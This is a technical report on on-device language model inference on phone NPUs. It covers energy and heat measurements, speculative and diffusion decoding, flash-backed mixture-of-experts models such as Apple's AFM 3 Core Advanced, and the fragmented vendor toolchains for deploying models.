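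MNN-AECS, a modified version of MNN, searches for the best cores once on each phone. It starts with the fastest core and adds others until the speed stops rising. It then tries fewer or smaller cores and looks for the most efficient set that is at most 8% slower than the fastest. An Android app can choose its cores without special permission, but setting clock rates requires control of the operating system. On iPhones, an app can choose only the number of threads. The search chose at most two cores on each of the seven phones and cut energy use by 23% on average, with no average loss of speed. It saved only about 10% on the Meizu 21, which doesn't lower the clock rate of idle cores.

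Poor settings also make NPUs waste energy. Cai and colleagues estimate that three changes to GENIE would cut decode energy by 53% and speed by 14%. The CPU would check more often whether the NPU had finished, the NPU would stay idle longer before going to sleep, and the CPU would run at its lowest clock rate. That saving would reduce the 320 millijoules in the table to about 150, still more than the CPU's 97. A lower clock rate can also save about half the energy used when decoding on the CPU.

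Phones often generate text faster than people read it. *EnerInfer* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an average reading speed of 4.8 tokens per second. The team, which includes Huawei researchers, lowered the clock rates of the NPU and memory during decode. On a high-end phone, a 1.3-billion-parameter model slowed from 33.4 to 11.7 tokens per second but generated 65% more tokens per joule.

That figure covers only the NPU and memory. Across two everyday tasks on phones and a laptop, the whole device used only 4% to 11% less energy, because the screen and other parts kept drawing power. A phone on its default settings drew at least 38% more power when it polished text on the device than when it sent the job to the cloud.

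### Heat and sustained load

Cai and colleagues designed their tests to limit the effects of heat. They cooled each phone's battery below 28 °C before a test, switched off the screen and network, and saw no throttling, which is when a chip lowers its clock rates to avoid overheating. At 56 tokens per second, generating 256 tokens takes less than five seconds. The results therefore apply to short requests on a cool phone. They also cover only Qualcomm chips, although the team expects NPUs from Apple and MediaTek to have a similar advantage in prefill.

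Zou and colleagues aimed to keep the back of a phone below 42 °C for comfort, but with the NPU and memory at full speed, it passed that limit within 100 seconds and reached 45 °C within 200. Most of the heat came from the NPU, not the memory. In another test, the phone started at 37 °C and answered one request after another. It generated 690 tokens in 40 seconds before reaching the limit, compared with 1,784 tokens in 165 seconds at lower clock rates. Predicting the temperature up to 21 seconds ahead and adjusting the clock rates in time increased the token count by another 28%.

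In *LLM Inference at the Edge*, Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026) ran the same essay prompt 20 times in a row, with one-second pauses. An iPhone 16 Pro running Qwen2.5-1.5B started at about 40 tokens per second, averaged 25 from the third run and ended at 23.7, 42% below its peak. A Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra slowed only from 12.2 to about 10, partly because the team kept its screen off and split the prompt into small pieces, which stretched prefill to a minute and a half.

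Both phones ran the model on the GPU, so the test doesn't show how much their NPUs would slow down. It does give a rough check on the battery estimates. The iPhone generated about 16,400 tokens using 5% of its charge, or roughly 330,000 tokens per full charge.

The only NPU in the test was the Hailo-10H, attached to a Raspberry Pi. Its speed stayed at 6.9 tokens per second, and its temperature never exceeded 60 °C. The speed matches Hailo's published figure for this model but is well below the 10 tokens per second that the company claims for models with 2 billion parameters. Tummalapalli and colleagues report that the whole system drew 1.87 watts, but that can't be right, since they list its idle power as about 3.5 watts.

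Throttling can slow prefill much more than decode. *ThermE* (2026) ran an 8-billion-parameter model for over two hours on an embedded chip at 48 °C. The wait for the first token grew to 2.43 times its normal length, while the time for each later token rose by only 11%. This would be expected if lower clock rates slow arithmetic more than memory. On the iPhone, however, prefill speed fell by half and decode speed by almost as much, so slower arithmetic doesn't fully explain the slowdown there.

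Short breaks to let a phone cool don't help much. In *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026), an iPhone lost about half its speed during long training runs, mostly within minutes. Pausing for three seconds after every step shortened the next step from 5.2 to 3.6 seconds, but each step took 6.6 seconds with the pause included, so training finished later than it would have without breaks. Training is a heavier load than inference, but the phone has to get rid of heat in the same way.

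*Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) warns that throttling can increase total energy use because the work takes longer. On the Samsung phone, however, the last run was the slowest but used the least energy per token, about 128 millijoules compared with an average of 146. That measurement comes from the phone's battery gauge, with the screen off. A lit screen would use more energy during a longer run and could cancel the saving.

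### More tokens from each pass over the weights

Speculative decoding suits Hexagon's matrix unit because draft tokens fill rows of its 32-row tiles that would otherwise hold padding. *Accelerating Mobile Language Model via Speculative Decoding and NPU-Coordinated Execution* found that an NPU can check up to about 32 draft tokens in nearly the time it takes to check one.

The main model accepts draft tokens up to the first wrong one, then adds one token of its own. If each guess has a probability *a* of being right, a draft of *k* tokens produces on average

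tokens per pass = 1 + *a* + *a*² + … + *a*ᵏ.

With *a* = 0.7, lengthening the draft from 8 tokens to 31 raises the output only from 3.2 tokens per pass to 3.3. With *a* = 0.9, the same change raises it from 6.1 to 9.7. Filling the tile is therefore worthwhile only if the guesses are accurate.

The study's system drafts text from the prompt because a separate draft model would take up memory and running time. This works well for summaries and questions about documents, where much of the answer already appears in the source. Simple copying often fails because the model would phrase the sentence differently, so the system adapts its drafts using the predictions the model already makes during prefill about what follows each word of the prompt. It also retains promising tokens after a rejection, since 38.5% of rejected tokens turned out to be correct a few steps later.

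Together with loading the decode graph during prefill, these methods cut the NPU's time per token from 57 to 15 milliseconds with Qwen2.5-1.5B, and from 72 to 42 with Llama 3.2 3B. The output is the same as with ordinary decoding. The gain over decoding on the CPU was much smaller, with the system running 1.06 to 1.78 times as fast. Simpler speculative decoding hardly helped the CPU, which has little spare arithmetic capacity for checking guesses. *Lever* (2026) similarly notes that limited parallel computing power makes speculative decoding less useful on phones than on server GPUs.

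Diffusion language models also fill the tile, but they are faster than conventional models only if each pass finalizes several tokens. *Efficient On-Device Diffusion LLM Inference with Mobile NPU* timed one pass of an 8-billion-parameter model over 32 tokens at 478 milliseconds on a Snapdragon 8 Elite's NPU and 4.2 seconds on its CPU. On the same chip, GENIE took about 74 milliseconds per token with the conventional 7-billion-parameter model, so a diffusion pass would have to finalize at least six or seven tokens to be faster. The paper's reported speedup of up to 3.9 times is over a conventional model run in the paper's own software, not in GENIE.

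Few blanks remain towards the end of a block, so settling that many tokens becomes harder, but each pass still takes almost as long. The system therefore starts on the next block early. It also has the CPU revise uncertain words in finished blocks while the NPU continues. The model solved 37.5% of the 200 math problems without these revisions and 43.5% with them. The slower method of reprocessing the whole text scored 39% on the CPU, so the faster system doesn't seem to be less accurate here, although 200 problems are too few to show that it is more accurate. For a 128-token answer, the diffusion model was faster than the conventional one on the two newer chips but slower on the Snapdragon 8 Gen 3.

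## Running larger models from flash storage

The phone tests so far used models of up to 8 billion parameters, small enough to fit in main memory. A 20-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up 10 GB, which leaves little of a 12 GB phone's memory for the operating system and other apps. The phone has far more flash storage, where it keeps apps and photos. Apple and Qualcomm both propose keeping most of a large model there and copying parts of it into main memory as needed.

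### Why flash stalls a standard mixture-of-experts model

Flash is much slower than DRAM. *NORmal* (2026), a proposal for a new type of phone memory, puts a phone's flash link at 10.8 GB per second, less than a fifth of the 60 GB per second that Cai and colleagues measured for main memory. Most phones in use have even slower flash, since those with the older UFS 4.0 storage standard read about 4 GB per second.

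Reading all 10 GB of a conventional model from flash for every token would limit it to about one token per second. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model reads less, but it selects experts anew for every token in each layer. An MoE model with 3 billion active parameters at 4 bits needs 1.5 GB of weights per token. Main memory delivers them in 25 milliseconds, which allows at most 40 tokens per second. Flash takes 139 milliseconds at 10.8 GB per second, which lowers the maximum to 7.2 tokens per second, or 2.7 if the flash reads at 4 GB per second.

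Apple works around this by changing experts less often, while Qualcomm keeps recently used experts in memory in case the next token needs them too.

### How AFM 3 Core Advanced works

In June 2026, Apple announced its third generation of Apple Foundation Models (AFM), developed with Google. Two of the models run on devices. AFM 3 Core is a conventional model with 3 billion parameters. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion parameters, uses 1 to 4 billion of them at a time, and handles text, images and speech.

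Suppose an app asks Core Advanced to summarize a long email. Apple has already set the number of active parameters for that type of task. While the model processes the prompt, a small dense block, a network that always runs in full, selects a set of experts. If any of these are not already in main memory, the device copies them there from flash. It then combines the selected experts with shared experts, which are active for every request, to form what is in effect an ordinary dense model that generates the summary. From time to time, the dense block selects again and the device swaps some of the experts.

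Apple doesn't say how often its on-device model reselects its experts. In *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, Simon (2026) monitored file reads, memory and power on a MacBook Pro with an M3 Max chip and found that the model did so about every 32 tokens. If 2 billion parameters are active and half belong to experts that can change, that half takes up 250 MB at 2 bits per parameter. Flash that reads 4 GB per second loads it in 63 milliseconds. Replacing it for every token would limit the model to 16 tokens per second, but replacing it every 32 tokens adds only 2 milliseconds per token on average. The shared experts reduce loading time further because they stay in memory.

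The example uses 2 bits because Simon found that the file holding all 20 billion parameters is 4.95 GB, or almost exactly 2 bits per parameter. The whole model could therefore fit in the memory of a 12 GB phone, if the phone uses the same file. Keeping it in flash is still worthwhile because a model that occupied 5 GB all day would push other apps out of memory. Two seconds after a long request on the Mac, Apple's model and the separate models that screen for unsafe content together used 2.0 GiB of memory. An open model of the same class, loaded in the usual way, used about 15 GiB.

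Core Advanced ran on the Neural Engine, drawing 4.2 watts in prefill and 3.8 in decode, while the GPU stayed idle. The design probably suits an NPU better than a standard MoE model does, because the NPU can repeat a fixed plan with the same weights between reselections, whereas a standard MoE model may need different experts for the next token.

Apple limits the model to its more capable devices. An answer in the Apple developer forum thread *Foundation Model Variation within the same iOS different hardware* lists the iPhone Air, iPhone 17 Pro and 17 Pro Max, iPads with an M4 or later, Macs with an M3 or later, and the Vision Pro headset with an M5. The iPads and Macs also need at least 12 GB of memory. Other devices that support Apple's AI features get AFM 3 Core. The list predates the iPhone 18 Pro.

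### The pruning experiment behind it

Apple based Core Advanced on a method that Hou, Chen and colleagues developed at Apple and the University of California, Santa Barbara, and described in *Instruction-Following Pruning for Large Language Models* (2025). The method keeps the full model intact and selects a different part of it for each prompt, whereas pruning normally deletes the least useful parts permanently.

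The selection takes place in the feed-forward blocks, which hold most of a language model's weights. Such a block multiplies its input *x* by a matrix W₁ to get a long list of intermediate numbers, applies an activation function σ, and multiplies the result by a second matrix W₂. Pruning adds a mask *m*:

output = (σ(*x*W₁) ⊙ *m*) W₂,

where ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. If the fifth entry in the mask is zero, the fifth intermediate number has no effect, so the device needs neither the fifth column of W₁ nor the fifth row of W₂. In the team's 9-billion-parameter model, each layer has 24,576 intermediate numbers, and the mask keeps 6,656 of them. That leaves 3 billion active parameters.

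A separate network with 302 million parameters reads the prompt and scores every intermediate number in every layer, and the highest scores determine the mask. Hou and colleagues trained this predictor and the main model together, first on ordinary text split into chunks, with each chunk used to choose the weights for predicting the next. They then trained on several million examples of instructions and answers.

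The table compares the pruned model with dense models of 3 and 9 billion parameters. Higher scores are better.

| Test | Dense, 3 billion | 9 billion pruned to 3 | Dense, 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 31.8 | 36.7 | 37.3 |
| Tool planning | 25.2 | 45.4 | 46.5 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 35.2 | 42.4 | 46.5 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 61.8 | 65.5 | 67.8 |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 15.8 | 18.6 | 24.8 |
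| WinoGrande (common sense) | 69.8 | 67.0 | 74.3 |

On MATH, the pruned model closed about 90% of the gap between the two dense models. On Arena-Hard it closed less than a third, and on WinoGrande it did worse than the small dense model. The small dense model was trained on 9 trillion tokens and the others on 5 trillion, so the benefit of pruning may be larger than it appears in the table.

One selection of experts can also serve a category of tasks. When the predictor was given only a general instruction to write Python code, rather than each problem, the HumanEval score fell from 42.4 to 40.9. The MATH score hardly changed. A phone could therefore keep the same experts in memory while its user makes similar requests.

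The speed tests are less relevant to phones because they ran on GPUs and didn't load weights from flash. With a 4,000-token prompt, selecting and loading the weights took 0.11 seconds, and the total wait for the first token was 0.47 seconds, compared with 0.85 for the full 9-billion-parameter model. In decoding, an MoE model with 2.7 billion active parameters took five times as long as the pruned model. The test generated four answers at once, so the MoE model might have needed different experts for each. That could explain at most about a fourfold slowdown, so its software was probably inefficient as well.

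Apple's product selects whole experts and reselects them during the answer, whereas Hou and colleagues' experiment selected individual rows and columns and kept the same selection throughout. Reselecting should help when a long answer changes subject, for example from history to arithmetic.

### What Apple's ratings cover

Apple had people rate Core Advanced only on speech, with the model at its smallest setting of 1 billion active parameters. On a five-point scale, its synthetic voice scored 4.15, compared with 3.87 for Apple's existing system. For conversational text, the scores were 4.24 and 3.82. In dictation, raters preferred the overall quality of Core Advanced in 44.7% of comparisons and that of the older system in 17.6%.

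These results support Apple's claims about better voices and dictation, but they don't show how well the model answers questions. Apple's text ratings cover AFM 3 Core. Raters preferred its answers to the 2025 model's on 45.6% of prompts and preferred the older model's on 23.3%. Apple ran all these comparisons itself, against its own earlier systems.

Apple promised to publish a technical report with updated evaluations later in the summer, but none appears to have come out by early December. In late October, Simon noted that Apple hadn't published a model card for Core Advanced either.

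### Qualcomm's claim and the cache hit rate

Qualcomm claims that its 2026 Hexagon NPU can run MoE models with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. The phone keeps most of the experts in flash and caches some in main memory. Qualcomm doesn't name a model or give a speed in its announcement, and it doesn't disclose how often the cache holds the experts a token needs.

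That last figure, the hit rate, largely determines the speed. If *h* is the share of the required weights already in memory, then for the phone in the earlier example,

time per token = 25 ms + (1 − *h*) × 139 ms.

Reading the active weights from main memory takes 25 milliseconds per token, whatever the hit rate. The rest of the time is spent fetching missing weights from flash. The formula assumes that the phone doesn't fetch and compute at the same time. At a hit rate of 80%, a token takes 25 + 0.2 × 139 = 53 milliseconds, which gives about 19 tokens per second.

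*CECAR* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured hit rates for Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B on a PC. The model has 30.5 billion parameters, of which 3.3 billion are active, according to *CCAMoE* (2026). That is almost exactly the size Qualcomm describes. The cache had room for 24 of each layer's 128 experts. With 4-bit weights, it would take up about 2.7 GB. The last column below applies the formula to these hit rates.

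| How the cache chooses what to discard | Hit rate | Calculated maximum on the phone |
|---|---|---|
| The expert used least often | 45% | 10 tokens/s |
| The expert unused for longest | 67% | 14 tokens/s |
| The expert whose next use is furthest away | 84% | 21 tokens/s |
| CECAR, which also changes the choice of experts | over 95% | over 31 tokens/s |

The third result is the best possible hit rate if the model's choice of experts stays the same. No real cache can achieve it, because that would require knowing which experts future tokens will need. CECAR exceeds this rate by changing which experts the model uses. It favors experts that are already in memory and likely to be useful again, and it skips a missing expert unless that expert ranks near the top.

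On the PC, with a 16 GB graphics card, CECAR generated 12.5 tokens per second, 4.5 times as fast as conventional MoE inference from the same drive. The experts on the PC took up about 57 GB at 16 bits per weight, so the phone would have a quarter as much data to fetch.

Kim and colleagues report a negligible loss of accuracy, but the changes can affect a model's output. They found that with a simpler method, which only checks whether an expert is in memory, the text diverged from the original model's after 23 tokens on average. If Qualcomm's software also changes the choice of experts, benchmark scores for the original model may not apply to the version on the phone.

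### A 35-billion-parameter model on an iPhone

*Paging the Experts* (Shams, 2026) tested this approach on an iPhone 17 Pro Max, which has an Apple processor rather than a Qualcomm one. The phone ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 20 GB model with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active. The software used MLX, Apple's open-source framework, which runs models on the GPU rather than the NPU.

The phone generated 1.8 to 3.2 tokens per second, slower than the average reading speed of 4.8 tokens per second that Zou and colleagues cite. The app's memory use peaked at 1.9 to 2.7 GiB, so the method solved the capacity problem.

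The model uses eight experts in each of its 40 layers, or 320 per token. If none are in the cache, the phone has to fetch 566 MB. This is much less than 1.5 GB because many of the active parameters, such as those in attention, are the same for every token and stay in memory. In a simulation based on expert selections recorded on the phone, a 512 MiB cache that discarded the least recently used expert had a hit rate of zero. The cache had room for 303 experts, but the model used at least 312 others between two uses of the same expert, so the cache always discarded an expert before its next use. A 576 MiB cache held 341 experts and raised the hit rate to 39%. Discarding experts at random from the 512 MiB cache gave a hit rate of 19%.

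Reading less data increased decode speed by less than the simple formula predicts. In a short live test, enlarging the cache from 512 to 1,024 MiB cut the data read by more than half but raised decode speed by only 41%, from 2.2 to 3.2 tokens per second. With the smaller cache, the phone fetched about 1.3 GB per second, far below the 10.8 GB per second in the earlier calculation. Fetching many small blocks and waiting for each layer's choice of experts probably took much of the time. The program also processed prompts one token at a time, so better software could improve on these results.

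By the phone's own power estimate, a 512-token run used about 1.9% of the battery, which equals roughly 26,000 tokens per charge. The iPhone 16 Pro tested by Tummalapalli and colleagues would produce about 330,000 tokens per charge with a 1.5-billion-parameter model held in memory. That twelvefold gap is large even for a rough comparison between different phones and methods.

### What the two parameter counts say about capability

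A model's total number of parameters limits how much it can store, including facts and specialized skills, while the number of active parameters determines how much computation goes into each token. Hou and colleagues kept 3 billion parameters active while increasing the total from 6 to 12 billion. Scores rose from 63.1 to 66.1 on MMLU and from 41.0 to 43.3 on HumanEval, but fell from 72.2 to 70.2 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The dense 9-billion-parameter model scored 67.8, 46.5 and 75.4 on the same tests, beating the 12-billion-parameter version on all three despite having fewer total parameters.

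By this evidence, Core Advanced should know more than a dense model with 4 billion parameters but perform worse than a dense one with 20 billion. Its 2-bit weights may reduce its accuracy further. In Simon's math tests, it finished last of four models. On 20 of the same problems, however, it used about a third as much energy as the most efficient open model. In its developer guide, Apple advises against using its on-device model for basic math, code or logical reasoning.

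Qualcomm's 30 billion parameters are not directly comparable with Apple's 20 billion either. A standard MoE model can use different experts for each token, so it may use much more than 3 billion parameters over a single sentence. Core Advanced normally has to generate about 32 tokens with the same selection of parameters. That restriction makes flash practical, but it also limits how flexibly the model can use its stored parameters.

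## Software tools and why they are fragmented

Apple and Qualcomm designed their flash-storage methods for particular kinds of model on their own chips. A developer with any other model has to convert it for each NPU the app's users might have, and every chip maker has its own tools for this. Nachin, who works at Meta on a deployment framework called ExecuTorch, describes the result as a combinatorial explosion of models and devices. Running ten models on eight kinds of chip takes 80 conversions. With a common layer, it would take 18 pieces of work, ten to bring in the models and eight to support the chips.

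### One model's route from PyTorch to an NPU

Most researchers write their models in PyTorch, a Python library. One such model, DETR, finds and labels objects in photos using a convolutional network followed by a transformer. In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) moved DETR to the DX-M1, an NPU from DEEPX that plugs into a small computer. Moving a model to a phone involves much the same steps.

The first step, export, turns the Python program into a fixed graph of operations, and can fail if the program's next step depends on the data. *ExecuTorch* reports that one export tool can handle over 80% of the models on a popular ranking of text generators. Input sizes may also have to be fixed. DETR normally accepts pictures of any size, but the NPU version accepts only 800 × 1,066 pixels. *From PyTorch to the NPU* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists fixing the sizes among the steps that most often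 need a person who understands both the model and the chip.

The next step replaces PyTorch's operations with ones that the NPU's tools accept. Many tools start from ONNX, a common file format for graphs. DETR has 708 operations in this format. If the NPU lacks an operation, the developer can sometimes build it from others. Some NPUs also expect data in a different order from PyTorch, which stores a color picture as all its red values, then all the green, then all the blue. These NPUs expect each pixel's three values together. Su and colleagues got incorrect results when they passed models in PyTorch's order straight to the converter for a Rockchip NPU.

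Quantization to 8 bits needs calibration data, a set of typical inputs that show how large the activations get. Suppose most activations in a layer lie between −4 and 4, but one photo produces a value of 40. If the tool sets the range by the largest value, only about 25 of the 255 INT8 values are left to represent activations between −4 and 4. A tool that averages the range over many photos is less sensitive to the outlier.

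This choice probably explains a large difference in Shin's results. ONNX Runtime's quantizer used the largest value, and quantizing just the convolutional part of DETR cut its detection score from 0.42 to 0.27, where 1 is perfect. DEEPX's compiler used a moving average and quantized slightly more of the network with no drop in score. The two tests used different numbers of photos and different picture sizes, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

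A model that is already quantized may not work at all on another company's NPU. Shin quantized ResNet-50 and submitted it to Qualcomm's tools, which compiled it and ran it on a Hexagon NPU without reporting an error. Its accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5% because the software ignored the scale factors in the file. When the model was quantized with Qualcomm's own tool instead, it reached 73.5% accuracy and ran 1.4 times as fast. DEEPX's compiler rejected the same kind of file with an error message, which is less convenient but much safer.

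Partitioning then divides the graph among the processors. DEEPX's compiler put DETR's convolutional part and its first attention block on the NPU and left the rest of the transformer on the CPU. The conversion succeeded and accuracy was intact, but processing one image took about a second. The NPU accounted for only 41 milliseconds of that time, or 4%, while the CPU took 911 milliseconds and most of the remainder was spent copying data between them.

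Compiling a model produces a file for one type of chip. Qualcomm's NPU compiler can also be hard to run where developers need it. Su and colleagues note that a Windows laptop with a Snapdragon chip has to emulate an Intel-type processor to compile a model for its own NPU.

In the last step, the app loads the compiled file through a runtime, the library that sends work to the chip. The file, runtime and driver versions have to match. In one of Shin's tests, a library was missing, so a model intended for an Nvidia GPU ran on the CPU and took 11.8 milliseconds instead of 0.4. The software still listed the GPU option as available.

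A developer can catch most of these errors by comparing the final output with PyTorch's, but has to repeat the comparison on each kind of chip. Shin ran one INT8 model with identical scale factors on several processors. Pairs of processors that used different integer routines gave the same answer for only 958 to 965 of 1,000 pictures, although their overall accuracy was about equal. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, their answers matched on all 1,000.

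### Who controls the main routes

Developers can choose from at least nine main software routes for running a model on an NPU. They differ in who writes the kernels, the routines that carry out individual operations on the chip. If the kernels are open, an outside programmer can find out why a model is slow and fix the problem.

| Route | Controlled by | NPUs it reaches | NPU kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
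| Core ML and Core AI | Apple | Apple's | Closed |
| AI Engine Direct and GENIE | Qualcomm | Qualcomm's | Closed |
| LiteRT | Google | Qualcomm's and MediaTek's; Apple's through Core ML | Closed, from the chip makers |
| ONNX Runtime and Windows ML | Microsoft | Qualcomm's, Intel's and AMD's | From the chip makers, mostly closed |
| OpenVINO | Intel | Intel's | Mostly open |
| Ryzen AI Software | AMD | AMD's | Mostly closed, with separate open tools |
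| ExecuTorch | Meta and the PyTorch project | Apple's, Qualcomm's, Arm's and others | Mostly from the chip makers |
| llama.cpp | Volunteers and companies | Qualcomm's | Open |
| MLX | Apple | None; it uses the GPU and CPU | Not applicable |

Several of these routes share the same lower layers. GENIE runs language models on top of AI Engine Direct, a library that many people still call QNN. ONNX Runtime reaches each NPU through a plug-in called an execution provider, which passes the model to the chip maker's software. Windows ML adds a shared copy of ONNX Runtime to Windows and downloads the right plug-in for each PC, so an app doesn't need to include all of them. ExecuTorch works similarly. According to Intel, it passes the operations that OpenVINO supports to OpenVINO, which can run them on an Intel CPU, GPU or NPU.

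Open kernels aren't necessarily fast. In the comparison by Cai and colleagues, llama.cpp was the only program with open kernels for the NPU, and it took more than ten times as long as GENIE in prefill. The other programs that used the NPU did so through Qualcomm's closed library.

### How Core ML chooses a processor

Core ML, Apple's older framework, does the partitioning automatically. Bryngelson worked out how by decompiling it. The software first checks which of the three processors can run each operation. It then estimates the cost of every possible pairing of an operation and a processor, using several hundred decision trees that Apple trained for the purpose. In simplified form, the cost is

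cost = the larger of (operations ÷ compute speed) and (bytes ÷ memory bandwidth) + launch cost + transfer cost.

Launching a run of consecutive operations on one processor adds overhead once, and moving data to another processor adds overhead each time. Core ML treats the whole model as a graph, with these overheads as distances, and searches for the shortest path from input to output.

One unsupported operation can move an entire model off the NPU and double its running time. Suppose a model has three operations. The first takes 0.2 milliseconds on the Neural Engine and 0.6 on the GPU, the second takes 0.1 on the GPU but can't run on the Neural Engine, and the third takes 0.2 on the Neural Engine and 0.5 on the GPU. Each launch takes 0.2 milliseconds and each transfer 0.3. Using the Neural Engine wherever possible takes 1.7 milliseconds, made up of 0.5 for computing, 0.6 for three launches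 and 0.6 for two transfers. The GPU can run all three operations in a single launch, which takes 1.4 milliseconds, so the whole model runs there. If the developer replaces the second operation with one that the Neural Engine can run in 0.1 milliseconds, the whole model can run on the Neural Engine in 0.7.

Core ML doesn't report which processor ran each part of a model. Before running the model, a developer can use the MLComputePlan interface to see the preferred processor and estimated workload for each operation. Apple also lets developers restrict Core ML to certain processors, such as the CPU and the Neural Engine but not the GPU. Bryngelson's direct access to the Neural Engine bypasses Core ML's planner, but isn't suitable for ordinary apps.

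In June 2026, Apple introduced Core AI as the successor to Core ML. InfoQ's *Apple Launches Core AI for Apple-Silicon Optimized On-Device Generative AI* (2026) describes it as a way to run models with up to 70 billion parameters through one interface to all three processors. Core ML remains for other kinds of model, such as decision trees, according to Apple's *Core AI*.

The first test version of Core AI gave developers less control than Core ML does over which processor runs a model. In *Compute unit specification for function runs*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer reported requesting the Neural Engine but seeing the GPU become busy. An Apple engineer replied that the setting was only a preference, and that an app could require the CPU alone but could not require the Neural Engine. Apple's profiling tool showed which processors were active, but not which operations they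 were running. The limited control is inconvenient for anyone trying to save battery power, because the same app could use the Neural Engine on one device and the GPU on another.

### Android's attempt at a common layer

Google tried to solve the problem for Android in 2017 with the Neural Networks API (NNAPI), introduced in Android 8.1. An app described its model using a standard set of operations. Android's runtime then divided the work among the processors whose makers had supplied drivers. In principle, a developer could support any phone's NPU without knowing which NPU the phone had.

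The available operations depended on the version of Android and on the drivers, which the chip maker had to update and the phone maker had to distribute. Two phones with the same chip could therefore support different operations. *Google Tweaks Plans for Updatable NNAPI Drivers in Android 13* (Rahman, 2026; originally published in 2022) describes Google's attempt to fix this. Google made the runtime updatable separately from Android and announced with Qualcomm that drivers would also arrive through Google Play Services, starting with Android 12. It then postponed the driver updates to Android 13. In February 2022, its engineers removed the remaining code for the original plan, although a Google manager said that a redesigned version was in testing.

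Google deprecated the Neural Networks API (NNAPI) in Android 15. Google's *NNAPI Migration Guide* explains that transformers and diffusion models had changed the field so quickly that developers needed frequently updated tools. Android Authority gives a different reason, that NNAPI standardized how apps requested work but left speed and reliability to each company's driver. The two explanations are compatible, because a fixed set of operations was bound to fall behind new models and slow driver updates lengthened the delay.

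For custom models, Google's replacement is LiteRT, a new version of its TensorFlow Lite runtime. Google can update LiteRT without waiting for a new Android release, which removes one cause of the delay. But LiteRT still relies on chip makers' software to reach their NPUs, and as of January 2026 it supported only Qualcomm and MediaTek NPUs. Google offered the NPU tools for its own Pixel phones only to selected developers, and Samsung had withdrawn its tools completely.

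### Why the fragmentation lasts

CPUs avoid much of this trouble because their instruction sets are public and change slowly. A program for an Arm phone from several years ago usually runs on a new one. Apple publishes no instruction set for its Neural Engine, and Bryngelson found 28 compiler targets for its chips. Keeping the instruction set private lets Apple redesign the circuits without breaking apps, since its compiler can translate the same model for the new chip, but only Apple can provide that compiler.

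Closed tools limit which models developers can use. *TileFuse* (2026), a project to write faster routines for AMD's NPUs, points out that many chip makers' tools don't directly support AWQ, a popular open format for 4-bit language models. AWQ gives each small group of weights its own scale factor and offset, but many NPU tools accept only one scale factor for a whole row or matrix. Someone who downloads an AWQ model may therefore have to quantize the original model again and retest the result.

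New chip generations bring new tools even within one company. *Benchmarking Vendor-Guided Optimizations on Edge NPUs* (2026) tested two Hailo chips on the same type of host computer. The Hailo-8 and Hailo-10H used different runtimes and different versions of Hailo's compiler (3.34 and 5.3, respectively). Su and colleagues report that Rockchip's NPUs also differ in the operations and number formats they support. An app maker that supports three generations from each of four companies could have 12 compiled files to test.

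Chip makers also have a commercial reason to keep their own tools. An app tuned for one company's NPU takes a lot of work to move to another's, and good proprietary software can make similar hardware look faster. It is hard to tell how much this motive matters, because companies also have an opposing interest, since an NPU that few apps use doesn't help sell phones. Qualcomm, for example, offers the open-source Hexagon-MLIR alongside its commercial tools. Absar and colleagues describe it as a work in progress that lets developers add new operations written in PyTorch or Triton, a language for writing kernels.

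### System models behind one interface

A developer who needs only common text features can avoid converting a model by using one that comes with the operating system. On Apple's devices, the app sends a prompt to the Foundation Models framework, and Apple handles the weights, quantization and choice of processor. In 2026, Apple extended the framework so that the same code can call models on servers, including Claude and Gemini, according to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Major AI and Developer Tool Updates* (2026). Android apps can use Gemini Nano through a toolkit called ML Kit.

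This is probably the most effective remedy for fragmentation in summarizing, rewriting and similar tasks. It doesn't help with a specialized model such as DETR, and an app for both iPhones and Android phones still needs two interfaces and two sets of prompts. The developer also loses control over changes to the model. One developer asked on Apple's forum whether an app could keep using a particular version of the model, so that an update wouldn't disrupt a multi-step task.

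### Packages compiled in advance

Core AI normally compiles a model for the device when an app first loads it, which can make the first use slow. Developers can instead compile the model before they distribute the app. In theory, this moves the work off the user's device and makes loading almost instant.

A team that moved the image generator Stable Diffusion XL from Core ML to Core AI found that it created images 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast at the same quality. But compiling in advance increased the first launch time on a Mac from about 650 seconds to 1,152. Some precompiled convolutions also gave wrong results on the Neural Engine without any error, although the same model was correct when compiled on the device. One size failed on the M3 Pro and A19 Pro, while a smaller one failed only on the M1. The software could also keep using old weights after an update, because it checked for changes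 to the program but not to the weights.

These are one team's reports about an early version, and Apple may fix the bugs. A more lasting limit is that precompiling works only for the A17 Pro, the M1 and newer chips, while iOS 27 runs on phones as old as the iPhone 11. Developers who support the older phones have to keep the slower method as well.

### A shared layer above the chip makers' software

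ExecuTorch offers the best evidence that a common layer can be fast. It reduces PyTorch's operations to a set of fewer than 300, and a separate module for each chip identifies which of them the chip can run. The module also sets the quantization rules, which should avoid the mismatch that ruined Shin's model on Hexagon. On a Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra, ExecuTorch processed prompts for Llama 3.2 1B at about 2,900 tokens per second on the NPU, compared with 2,300 for Qualcomm's own software. Its decoding was slightly slower, at 47 tokens per second compared with 52. Both use Qualcomm's kernels, so the extra layer seems to add little overhead.

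The benefit disappears if the layer fails to pass the work to the NPU. On the same phone, an image-recognition transformer took 3.8 milliseconds on the NPU with ExecuTorch, 91 with LiteRT and 176 with ONNX Runtime. LiteRT and ONNX Runtime fell back mostly to the CPU. ONNX Runtime needed only 84 milliseconds when it used the CPU alone, so choosing the NPU more than doubled the time. ExecuTorch's developers ran these tests, and engineers who know LiteRT or ONNX Runtime better might have got more of the model onto the NPU. That would still be a problem, since an ordinary developer shouldn't need such expertise to use a common layer.

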